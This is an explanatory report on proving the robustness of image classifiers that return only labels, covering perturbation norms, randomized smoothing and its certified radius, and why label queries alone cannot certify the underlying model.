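# Certifying robustness from labels alone: what a hard-label black-box classifier still lets a certifier guarantee

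## The setting: a model that returns only labels, and what a certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for a particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most methods for producing such a proof use the classifier's structure, weights and intermediate values. In the hard-label black-box setting, the certifier (whoever is trying to produce the proof) sees none of these. The certifier can only submit inputs and read back one class name for each, as often as time and money allow.

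Researchers began to look for such proofs after they found how little it takes to change a classifier's answer. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed how to compute small changes to an input that make a trained model misclassify it. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and the altered input is an adversarial example. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, an image network that may recognise a tiger cat correctly but return "bus" once someone shifts the pixel values slightly in the right direction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely has the same effect unless it is large.

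### Measuring a small change

An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, conveniently scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of d changes added to the image. The literature mostly measures the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

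Brightening one pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 0.3 and darkening another by 0.4 gives a perturbation with ℓ1 norm 0.7, ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4. The three norms can differ far more on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers. Shifting every number by one grey level out of 255, a change nobody would notice, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5 and an ℓ1 norm of about 590.

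Most results on label-only certification concern the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 norm of 1.0 permits a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000 pixels (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). None of the three norms matches human perception very well. Rotating a photograph by a degree or two alters many pixel values at once, so the norm of the difference can be large even though the picture looks the same. Norm-based guarantees usually don't cover such changes.

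### What the certifier can see

The terms for describing access to a model come from research on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, sets them out. With white-box access, a person knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. With black-box access, a person can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Some models return scores, one number per class, which users usually read as the model's confidence. Others return only the winning class, called a hard label. Sending one input and getting one hard label back is a label query.

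Many products have no use for scores, so their models may return only labels. A speech recogniser returns a transcript, and a brand detector returns the brand's name. Brendel and colleagues wrote that scores are rarely accessible in real applications, and they worked with two commercial recognition models that returned only labels. An operator may also withhold scores because they help an attacker. By observing how a score changes with the input, an attacker can estimate its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest, without seeing the weights. Hiding the scores makes this harder but does not make the model safe. Label-only attacks exist, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

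This report assumes that the certifier sees only the model's labels, but the attacker may have full access to the model, for example through stolen weights. A certificate covers every perturbation in some region, no matter how the attacker finds it, so a proof built from label queries alone also holds against such an attacker.

### A proof compared with a failed attack

If a strong attack searches the region around an image and finds no perturbation that changes the label, a better attack might still find one. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each. A certificate rules out such an attack by showing that no perturbation within the region changes the label.

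*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines two properties of a certified radius. A radius R for a classifier at an input x is sound if every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R gets the same label as x. A sound radius is complete if any larger radius would include an input with a different label. A certificate must be sound, but it need not be complete. Most methods that scale to large models give up completeness and return either a radius that is safe but possibly too small, or no radius. A small certified radius therefore means that little has been proved, and the model may be far more robust.

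Brau and colleagues also distinguish a model's robustness from how easily it can be proved. A model may be very robust yet offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier, which splits the inputs with a flat boundary, allows an exact proof from a one-line formula, but if the boundary runs close to the data, the proof covers only tiny changes to the inputs.

A certificate built from random sampling can be wrong, because the certifier estimates some quantity from a finite sample. The certifier therefore fixes in advance a failure probability α, the allowed chance that the sampling produces a false certificate. If the evidence is too weak to support any claim at that level, the procedure abstains, returning no label or no certificate. For smoothed models, label queries can establish only probabilistic guarantees of this kind.

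A certificate shows that a label is stable, but people most commonly misread it as a sign that the label is right. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) imagine a randomised classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class three times out of four. Every input would receive a certificate, yet the classifier would be useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then applies to the attacker's label. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates as now presented may give users a false sense of security. This is a fair warning about deployment, where nobody knows the true class, but it doesn't invalidate the mathematics.

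On a test set, where the true classes are known, researchers can also take correctness into account. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, for a model with a plain accuracy of 67%. For about 18% of the test images, the label was therefore right but the certificate was missing or too small.

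The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jin and colleagues exploited the rounding to find adversarial examples just inside computed radii, with success rates above 50% on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on a small neural network. They attacked exact and conservative certificates, not sampled ones, but any implementation that computes a radius in floating-point numbers has to account for rounding.

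### One region, several radii

The certified region at an input is the set of all perturbations under which the label provably does not change, and it can have any shape. A certified radius in a given norm is the radius of a ball, in that norm, that fits inside the region. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) first find the region and then compute the radii from it.

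For an input with only two pixel values, every perturbation is a vector in the plane. Suppose the certified region is a disc of radius 1. This disc is itself an ℓ2 ball, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1. The largest ℓ1 ball that fits inside is a diamond whose corners touch the circle, so its radius is also 1. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits is a square with sides parallel to the axes. Its corners are √2 times its radius from the centre, so its radius is about 0.71. With d pixel values, the factor √2 becomes √d. For the 224 by 224 colour image, a round region of ℓ2 radius 1 therefore contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 1/388, about two thirds of a grey level.

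Stretching the disc into an ellipse that is twice as wide and equally tall doubles its area. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii stay at 1, the ℓ2 radius because the nearest part of the boundary has not moved, but the ℓ∞ radius grows from 0.71 to 0.89. Tilting the ellipse by 45 degrees returns the ℓ∞ radius to 0.71 and raises the ℓ1 radius to 1.26. A method can thus certify a much larger region than its predecessor and show no improvement in the norm that people happen to report.

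### Noisy copies and a vote

Someone who has only labels cannot use methods that certify a model from its weights, but can still query the model at many points around the input. The standard way to turn those labels into a proof is randomized smoothing, which builds a smoothed classifier g from the given model, the base classifier f. For an input x, g(x) is the label that f is most likely to return when random Gaussian noise is added to x. In practice, g(x) is estimated by sending many noisy copies of x to f and taking the most frequent label. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, and it is the same for every input. The top-label probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most likely label on a noisy copy of x.

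In two dimensions, one can draw this by colouring the plane according to the label f returns at each point. Suppose the drawing has a large blue area, a red one to the right, some green above, and thin red streaks that run into the blue. The point x lies on one of these streaks within the blue area, so f returns red at x. Of 1,000 noisy copies scattered around x in a round cloud whose width is set by σ, perhaps 900 land on blue, 60 on red and 40 on green. The smoothed classifier therefore returns blue at x, with p_A near 0.9.

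A small move of x may cross the edge of a streak and flip the label f returns. For g, the whole cloud moves with x, and the new cloud overlaps almost entirely with the old one. A shift of a tenth of σ changes the probability of any label by at most about four percentage points, regardless of the map of colours or its number of dimensions. If blue had a probability of 90% before the move, it has at least 86% afterwards, so g still returns blue. The certificate makes this argument exact and gives a radius that grows with σ and p_A.

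The proof applies only to g. In this example f returned a different label at x, and label queries alone cannot certify f without further assumptions. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on the 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial one.

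### From heuristic to theorem, and a clash of names

Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018 proposed heuristic defences that pooled a model's answers over randomly disturbed inputs, but they proved no guarantees. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) supplied the first proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can affect the distribution of a randomised computation's results. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records, which let them limit how much a small change to the image can change the model's average output. Their method averaged scores and could place the noise inside the network, so it was not yet a label-only scheme. Li and colleagues soon proved a stronger bound with tools from information theory. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee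 for Gaussian noise that needs only the probabilities of the labels and is tight, meaning that no larger guarantee is possible without more information about f.

In 2020 Mohapatra and colleagues explicitly assumed a model that returns only class labels, and asked what a certifier could learn from those labels besides their totals. It can also use where the labels fall among the sampled points. If the red ones gather on one side of x, the probability of blue falls toward that side, and the certifier can estimate the slope. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, worked on the same idea at the same time and described the two ℓ2 certificates as identical.

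The two groups named the result differently. Mohapatra and colleagues count the derivatives that the certifier measures at x. A certificate that uses only label probabilities at x, such as p_A, is zeroth-order, and one that also uses the gradient of the top-label probability is first-order. Levine and colleagues name a certificate by the property of g that its proof uses. They call a certificate from p_A alone first-order because its proof uses a limit on slope, and one that adds the gradient second-order because its proof also uses a limit on curvature. This report uses Mohapatra and colleagues' names from here on.

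## What label queries can and cannot prove about the model itself

To certify f itself, and not a smoothed version of it, a certifier would have to show that f returns the same label at x and at every other point of a ball around x. Suppose the certifier has sent f a million points from the ball and every answer was "blue". That looks like overwhelming evidence, but it doesn't amount to a proof, for a reason that takes three steps:

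1. The certifier knows f only at the points it has queried.
2. At any other point, f may return any label.
3. Some other classifier f′ therefore returns blue at all million points and red somewhere else in the ball. The answers are the same for f and f′, so a certificate issued on those answers would be false for f′.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. As long as every answer is blue, the certifier sends the same queries it would send to a classifier that always returns blue, so f′ can have its red spot anywhere the certifier doesn't query.

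Choosing queries at random doesn't help either. If we divide the ball into N small pockets and colour a randomly chosen one red, the probability that any of Q queries lands in it is at most Q/N, which goes to zero as N grows. A certifier that certifies the all-blue classifier with probability p therefore falsely certifies the one with the red pocket with probability at least p − Q/N. So if a certifier keeps the chance of a false certificate below α for every possible f, it can certify even the all-blue classifier with probability at most α, and must nearly always abstain.

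### How little a random sample covers

Suppose the red pocket fills one millionth of the ball. A uniformly random query misses it with probability 0.999999, so 100,000 independent queries all miss it with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. The certifier needs about 4.6 million queries for a 99% chance of hitting it at least once.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest cube around an input in which an explanation of a model's output stays accurate, and treats robustness as a special case. If F is the share of a region that is nearly as bad as its worst point, then Q uniform queries all miss that share with probability at most exp(−QF). The paper concludes that a finite number of queries can certify a region only approximately when the model is arbitrary. Its authors also knew of no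 work that certified the robustness of an original model from queries alone. Their most promising search strategy sends more queries to places where the explanation already fits badly. Hard labels can't guide a search this way, because the label stays the same until a query lands in the region where it changes.

In many dimensions, a region with only a millionth of a ball's volume can still span most of the ball's width. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In that many dimensions, an inner ball with 0.9 times the radius holds 0.9^3072 of the volume, about 10^−141, so practically all uniform samples fall in the thin shell outside it. A classifier could be wrong at every point of the inner ball except x, and no feasible number of uniform queries would reveal the errors.

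The pocket can be the part of the ball beyond a flat boundary. If that boundary is about 9% of the ball's radius from x, it cuts off roughly one millionth of the ball, so the certifier still can't rule it out after 100,000 blue answers.

### Can f really return anything?

Step 2 is the one to doubt. Digital images don't form a continuum, and a trained network is not an arbitrary function.

An image with 256 grey levels has finitely many neighbours, so the certifier could in principle query them all, but Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number for a single handwritten digit from the MNIST collection at over 10^200. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured in queries, where black-box access becomes equivalent to white-box access only as the number of queries approaches infinity.

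The alternative is to assume something about f. If any red region in the ball were thick enough to contain a smaller ball of a quarter of the radius, a finite grid of queries would be enough, and the argument would fail. But the grid would need at least 3^3072 points, about 10^1466, because each query rules out only a tiny fraction of the smaller ball's possible positions. The certifier also couldn't check the assumption with label queries. A useful assumption has to restrict the shape of the boundary much more.

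### What a certifier gains from knowing the boundary's shape

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) works out which assumptions are enough for certification. In its setting, a customer buys a two-label classifier h and can access it only through a label query oracle, which takes an input x and returns the label h(x). The customer knows that h belongs to some class H, such as the classifiers that split the plane with a straight line, but not which member of H it is.

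The certifier draws m inputs from the customer's data, makes at most q queries in total, and estimates the robust loss, which is the probability that a random input is misclassified or has a differently labelled point in its perturbation region. A class of classifiers H admits (m, q) black-box query certification if the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in H and every distribution of data. Here m and q may depend only on ε and δ. The estimate is an average over inputs and doesn't certify any single input, but in the paper's examples the certifier computes it by deciding, one input at a time, whether each counts toward the loss.

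In the easiest example, a straight line separates the two labels and the perturbation region is an ℓ1 ball of radius 1, a diamond around x. The certifier queries x and the diamond's four corners. If a corner's label differs from x's, that corner is an adversarial example. If all five labels agree, the whole diamond has that label, because each side of a straight line is convex, meaning it contains the full segment between any two of its points. Five queries therefore determine exactly whether the classifier is robust at x, so the only error in the estimated robust loss comes from sampling the inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 738 inputs and 3,690 queries are enough to estimate the robust loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

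If the diamond is replaced with a disc of radius 1, no finite number of queries is enough. A straight boundary can cut off a sliver of the disc between two neighbouring query points on the rim, and a boundary that just misses the disc produces the same answers. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues put all the data at the centre of the disc and use a duality that turns each query into a line and the unknown boundary into a hidden point. Each answer then tells the certifier which side of a line the hidden point is on, and the certifier must decide whether the point lies inside the disc. An opponent chooses the answers so that the lines so far always confine the point to a cell containing a piece of the circle. Whenever the certifier stops, the cell still contains points both inside and outside the circle, so the opponent can place the hidden point where the verdict is wrong.

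The proof covers only deterministic certifiers, with randomised ones left to future work. Extending it to randomised certifiers looks short. Once the certifier's random choices are fixed, a budget of q queries with two possible answers each allows fewer than 2^q different query points. Take a line in a random direction that either cuts the disc or misses it by a tiny margin. If the margin is small enough, the answers at all those points are almost surely the same in both cases.

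The certifier fails here only on borderline inputs, and tolerant certification allows errors on those. It adds a slightly larger disc, of radius 1 + γ, and accepts any estimate between the robust losses for the small and large discs, give or take ε. A regular polygon fits between the two circles, and its corners serve the same purpose as the diamond's. Eight corners are enough for a tolerance γ of 10%, 23 for 1% and 71 for 0.1%. The total number of queries grows in proportion to 1/(√γ ε²).

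Tolerance removes the need to locate the boundary exactly, but certification still depends largely on the boundary being a straight line. Ashtiani and colleagues show this with a class that is impossible to certify even with tolerance, in which each classifier returns 1 at a single point of the plane and 0 everywhere else. Whatever the certifier answers, that point, like an unqueried pocket shrunk to a point, can sit at an unqueried place inside the small disc or outside the large one, whichever makes the answer wrong. Yet the class is very easy to learn by the usual measure, the VC-dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Its VC-dimension is 1, while that of straight lines in the plane is 3.

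The positive examples all rely on what Ashtiani and colleagues call a witness set, a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether x has a differently labelled neighbour. An attack that chose all its queries in advance and always found an adversarial example when one existed would supply such a set, so it would also be a certifier. Existing label-only attacks on neural networks don't have this guarantee.

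None of this transfers easily to image classifiers. The polygon is practical only in the plane, because in 3,072 dimensions a solid with flat faces that fits between two balls whose radii differ by 10% has more than 10^500 corners. A certifier who knew that the boundary was flat could find it with a more efficient search, but nobody can assume that a neural network's boundary is flat.

### Three guarantees that people confuse

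Without a witness set, the certifier cannot claim that f makes no error anywhere in the region. Label queries can still support two other claims, either of which is easily mistaken for this one.

One claim is that f makes few errors under random perturbations. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of f at x as the probability that its label stays the same under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution within the ball. An unqueried pocket where the label differs doesn't refute this claim, because a pocket with a millionth of the probability changes the result by only a millionth.

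*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that tests such claims. The user sets a threshold for the share of wrong labels, a margin of error η and a failure probability, and the tool samples until it can return a yes or no. It needs only independent samples and a model that doesn't carry information from one query to the next. Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating the share directly would take over 55 million samples and more than 1,083 hours of GPU time for a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and a failure probability of 1%. PROVERO instead runs a series of tests that use varying margins and need fewer samples, and it handled large networks within an hour.

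Even then, the result holds only at a stated confidence level. Mu and Lim point out that no finite sample can verify the share of errors itself. They object that the usual guarantee nests one probability inside another, since it allows a certain share of errors and a certain chance of being wrong about that share, and that somebody has to justify both numbers.

In this literature, "black-box" can include methods that need a model's scores. Zhao lists adaptive multi-level splitting among the black-box estimators. This technique for very rare errors moves samples step by step towards failure, and it needs scores to tell which samples are closer. With only hard labels, the certifier can only count how many samples fail.

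A small share of errors under random perturbations is very weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker, who doesn't choose perturbations at random. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness to both random perturbations and attacks on 229 trained models. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations change each pixel value by at most eight grey levels, and their column counts only images that the model classifies correctly when unperturbed. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

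| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct under random perturbations | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| With adversarial examples (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

A larger model doesn't close the gap. ViT-Large, an image transformer with 307 million parameters, kept the right label under 99.3% of random perturbations after standard training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was also 0.0%. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per image, so their figures are estimates. Even if the model labels all 100 correctly, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it mislabels less than about 3% of that image's perturbations. The results still matter for the argument about unqueried pockets because they show that such pockets are normal in trained networks, not just hypothetical.

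The share of perturbations that leave the label correct also depends on their distribution. At a radius of 0.12 (about 31 grey levels), the standard ResNet-18 kept the right label under 47% of uniform perturbations but only about 31% of Gaussian ones.

There is a good case for probabilistic robustness where nobody is attacking. Zhao argues that safety engineers mostly need the failure rate to stay below an acceptable level, not to be exactly zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, supports the case further by showing that learning to resist all perturbations can take arbitrarily more data than ordinary learning, while learning to resist most of them need not take more. For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also derives guarantees for random perturbations, but it uses the margin between the model's scores,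 which a label-only certifier doesn't have.

Label queries can also support the worst-case claim that randomized smoothing makes, that no perturbation in the region changes the label of g. Zhao warns against classifying smoothing as probabilistic robustness just because it uses random noise.

Baluta and colleagues draw two classifiers to show that the one with the more distant nearest error can do worse after smoothing. The first classifier's nearest error is quite far from x, but beyond that distance it is wrong over most of the ball. The second has an error close to x but is right over most of the ball. The first is more robust by nearest error, yet after smoothing it returns the wrong label at x, while the second returns the right one. A certifier who plans to smooth a model should therefore care about its share of errors under the noise, not the distance to its nearest error.

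### Why averaging escapes the argument

Even with smoothing, f may return any label at points nobody has sampled. But the label of g at x depends only on how often f returns each label across noisy copies of x. If f changes only in a region where one in a million noisy copies falls, no label probability at x changes by more than one millionth. If a tenth of the copies fall in the region, random queries will soon land there. The classifier f′ that defeated the certifier is therefore now either easy to detect or has almost no effect on the label probabilities at x.

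The same pocket may hold more of the noise after an attacker moves x, but the overlap between the old and new clouds limits the increase, whatever f does. The reason is visible in the formula for the probability that f returns class c on a noisy copy of x:

p_c(x) = ∫ 1[f(z) = c] φ_σ(z − x) dz

Here φ_σ is the density of the Gaussian noise, and the bracket equals 1 where f returns c and 0 elsewhere. Because x appears only inside φ_σ, moving x shifts a smooth weighting across a fixed pattern of labels, so p_c is smooth no matter how jagged f is. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes this as Lipschitz continuity, meaning that p_c can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance x moves.

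Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a certificate. Suppose f alternates between blue and red in stripes a thousandth of σ wide. Its label flips very close to every input, yet the probability of blue under noise is almost exactly one half everywhere. That probability is very smooth, but neither label has a clear enough lead to certify. The certifier needs a model with one label that is clearly the most frequent under noise, and enough queries to show it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that white-box verifiers are typically limited to smaller models of known architecture, whereas smoothing works with any model but needs a large number of runs to estimate the probabilities with high confidence.

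## The certificate from label probabilities at one input

Suppose the certifier is given the exact probability that f returns each label on a noisy copy of x. Real certifiers have only counts, so they use confidence bounds in place of these probabilities. The most likely label is blue, with probability p_A. An attacker then moves the input to x + δ, and the certifier must determine whether g still returns blue there.

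The new share of blue votes depends on where f returns blue, and p_A gives only the total. But the certifier can ask how small the new share could possibly be:

minimise P(f(x + δ + ε) = blue) over all classifiers f with P(f(x + ε) = blue) = p_A

Here ε is the Gaussian noise. If this minimum is above one half, g returns blue at x + δ for every classifier with this p_A, including the real one. Cohen and colleagues found an exact one-line solution, even though the search covers every way of colouring a space with thousands of dimensions.

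### The worst classifier has a flat boundary

The easiest proof to follow is one that Levine and colleagues give, which reduces the problem to a single dimension.

1. Choose coordinates so that x is at 0 and x + δ lies on the first axis, at distance r = ‖δ‖. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so this changes nothing. Along all the other axes, the noise around x and the noise around x + δ are identical. All that matters is h(t), the share of noisy copies at position t on the first axis that f labels blue. It can be any function with values between 0 and 1.

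2. Compare the two clouds at position t. The density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is exp(rt/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), which rises steadily with t. (The exponent printed in Levine and colleagues' proof lacks a factor of r/σ, but the ratio still rises, and the proof needs nothing more.)

3. Put blue where this ratio is lowest. Suppose some blue lies to the right of some red. Swap equal amounts of the two, as measured by the old cloud. The old share of blue is still p_A, but the new share has fallen. No such swap is possible once all the blue lies to the left of a single threshold, so that arrangement is the worst case.

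4. Place the threshold so that a share p_A of the old cloud lies to its left. Write Φ(u) for the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below u, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. The threshold is then at t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

5. The new cloud is centred a distance r further right, so its share of blue is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

In the full space, the worst classifier returns blue on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another label on the other side. Mathematicians call each side a half-space. The share of blue stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is positive, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

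R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

If p_A = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, then R is about 0.42, because Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. That is, four fifths of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The share of blue is still at least 67% after a move of 0.2, but it may fall to 50% after a move of 0.42 and to 44% after a move of 0.5.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which Cohen and colleagues consider crucial because nobody knows which assumptions modern networks satisfy. f can even be random, so the same input can get different labels on different queries. The theorem also holds if the certifier knows only a lower bound on p_A, because a larger p_A can only raise the minimum.

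Step 3 is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 result on statistical tests. Suppose a statistician sees one point, drawn from the cloud around either x or x + δ, and has to say which. When the point comes from the cloud around x, she may answer "x + δ" at most 20% of the time. According to the lemma, her best rule is to answer "x + δ" wherever the ratio of the density around x + δ to the density around x exceeds some cutoff. If we read every label other than blue as the answer "x + δ", the worst classifier for p_A = 0.8 is this rule. The certified radius is the distance at which the best test with a false alarm rate of 1 − p_A detects the move half the time.

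### Why the radius can exceed a simple slope limit

The limit on how fast the probability can change, about four percentage points for each tenth of σ, or 0.4/σ per unit of distance, gives a cruder radius. Blue's probability starts p_A − 0.5 above one half, so the input must move at least (p_A − 0.5)σ/0.4 before blue loses its majority. This radius is valid, but it assumes that the probability can fall at its steepest rate over the whole distance. A Gaussian-smoothed probability can fall that steeply only near one half, and it must fall slowly at first if it starts close to 1.

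Levine and colleagues use a more precise limit from earlier work, which is that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero when p_A is one half, so dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. The table compares the two radii in multiples of σ.

| p_A | Radius from the simple slope limit | Radius from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
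| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.25 | 3.09 |

The simple limit certifies at most about 1.25σ, whereas the theorem's radius grows without bound as p_A approaches 1. The theorem's radius has no upper bound because Gaussian noise reaches every point in space. If f returned anything but blue in some region, however distant, a few noisy copies would land there, so p_A could equal 1 only if f returned blue practically everywhere.

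### What it means for the radius to be tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p_A. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space classifier from step 3 has the observed p_A but makes g return a different label at x + δ.

The result also shows that the region p_A alone can certify is exactly the ball, with no extension in any direction, because p_A does not determine which way the flat boundary faces.

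The certificate is tight for the information it uses, but the real g may be far more robust. Suppose f labels the whole space in a fine mosaic, with four blue tiles for every red one. Then p_A is 0.8 at x and everywhere else, so no perturbation changes g's label. The certified radius is still 0.84σ, because counting labels cannot distinguish the mosaic from a flat boundary.

A flat boundary is also dangerous in only one direction. If it lies to the right of x, moving x to the left makes blue more frequent. A classifier f is equally vulnerable in every direction if it returns blue inside a ball centred on x that holds 80% of the noise, and red outside. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, g would then keep its label under any perturbation up to about 8σ, nearly ten times the certified radius.

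The certificate is exact when f is a two-label classifier with a flat boundary. More than half of the noisy copies then fall on the same side of the boundary as x, so g returns the same labels as f. Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius in this case equals the distance from x to the boundary, whatever σ is. A larger σ lowers p_A by just enough to cancel its effect on the formula.

### Using how the other votes are split

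So far the certificate has grouped all labels other than blue together. This is pessimistic when there are many labels, because blue can win with less than half of the votes. Let red be the second most frequent label, and let p_B be its probability.

The same argument now applies twice. After a move of length r, the share of blue is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). Red gains most if it occupies the half-space furthest along δ, so its share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Blue is certain to win while the first number is larger than the second. Setting them equal gives the general form of Cohen and colleagues' theorem:

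R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If there are only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again. With more labels, using p_B can give a much larger radius. Suppose blue gets 60% of the votes and four other labels get 10% each. Pooling the four into one label with 40% gives a radius of 0.25σ. Using p_B = 0.1 gives 0.77σ, about three times as much.

| p_A | p_B | Radius with the other labels pooled | Radius using p_B |
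|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25σ | 0.77σ |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | none | 0.46σ |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 2.33σ | 2.45σ |

In the third row, blue has a clear lead but no majority, so a certifier who pools the other labels must abstain. In the last row, so few votes go to other labels that it hardly matters how they are split. Counting the runner-up separately therefore helps most on inputs where f returns many different labels under noise.

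This version is tight too. The worst-case classifier has two parallel boundaries perpendicular to δ, with blue on the near side, red on the far side and all other labels in the band between them. Moving the input along δ by just over R makes red more probable than blue. The construction works whenever p_A + p_B is at most 1, which is always true of exact probabilities.

It also shows that, with exact probabilities and Gaussian noise, knowing the probabilities of the third and later labels at x does not strengthen the ℓ2 guarantee. The worst classifier can match them all by dividing up the middle band, and red overtakes blue at the same distance as before.

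In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, because bounding each label's probability separately from a finite sample adds estimation error. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) notes that this choice rules out certificates when p_A ≤ 0.5, so some inputs that g classifies correctly get no certificate for even the smallest perturbation.

### Noise that changes a few values completely

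Gaussian noise suits certifying against an attacker who changes many input values slightly. Another attacker might change only a few values, but by any amount. The ℓ0 distance, which counts how many values differ, is the usual measure of such changes. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to certify against them with noise that replaces values at random.

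Their method applies the argument of step 3 to any kind of noise. It divides the possible noisy inputs into regions where the ratio of new to old probability is constant. It then sorts the regions by this ratio, lowest first, and labels them blue in that order until they hold a share p_A of the old noise, splitting the last region if necessary. The share of the new noise in the blue regions is the smallest possible for any classifier that labels a share p_A of the old noise blue.

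Suppose the noise on a black-and-white image keeps each pixel with probability 0.8 and flips it with probability 0.2. If the attacker flips one pixel, the noise distributions around the original and attacked images differ only at that pixel. The pixel has its original colour in 80% of noisy copies of the original image and 20% of noisy copies of the attacked image. With p_A = 0.9, the worst classifier returns blue on all copies where the pixel has its original colour and on half of the rest. Blue then has probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 under noise around the attacked image. This is above 0.5, so the certificate covers any change to a single pixel. If the attacker flips two pixels, the same calculation has three groups of copies and blue's probability can drop to 0.30, so there is no certificate for two.

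A certifier could produce the same noisy images by adding Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.59 and rounding each pixel to black or white. Flipping one pixel is a move of ℓ2 length 1, so the Gaussian certificate also applies, but only if p_A is above about 0.954. The direct calculation needs only 0.875 and no extra queries. Its threshold is lower because it covers only classifiers that take the rounded image as input, while the Gaussian proof must also hold for classifiers that use the values before rounding.

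Lee and colleagues measured this effect on black-and-white MNIST digits. For the same network and noise, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels by the direct calculation and 1.80 by the Gaussian one. A network trained and certified with ordinary Gaussian noise reached 2.38. With the new noise, 53.8% of ImageNet images were certified as correct against a change to one colour value of one pixel, compared with 37.2% with Gaussian noise.

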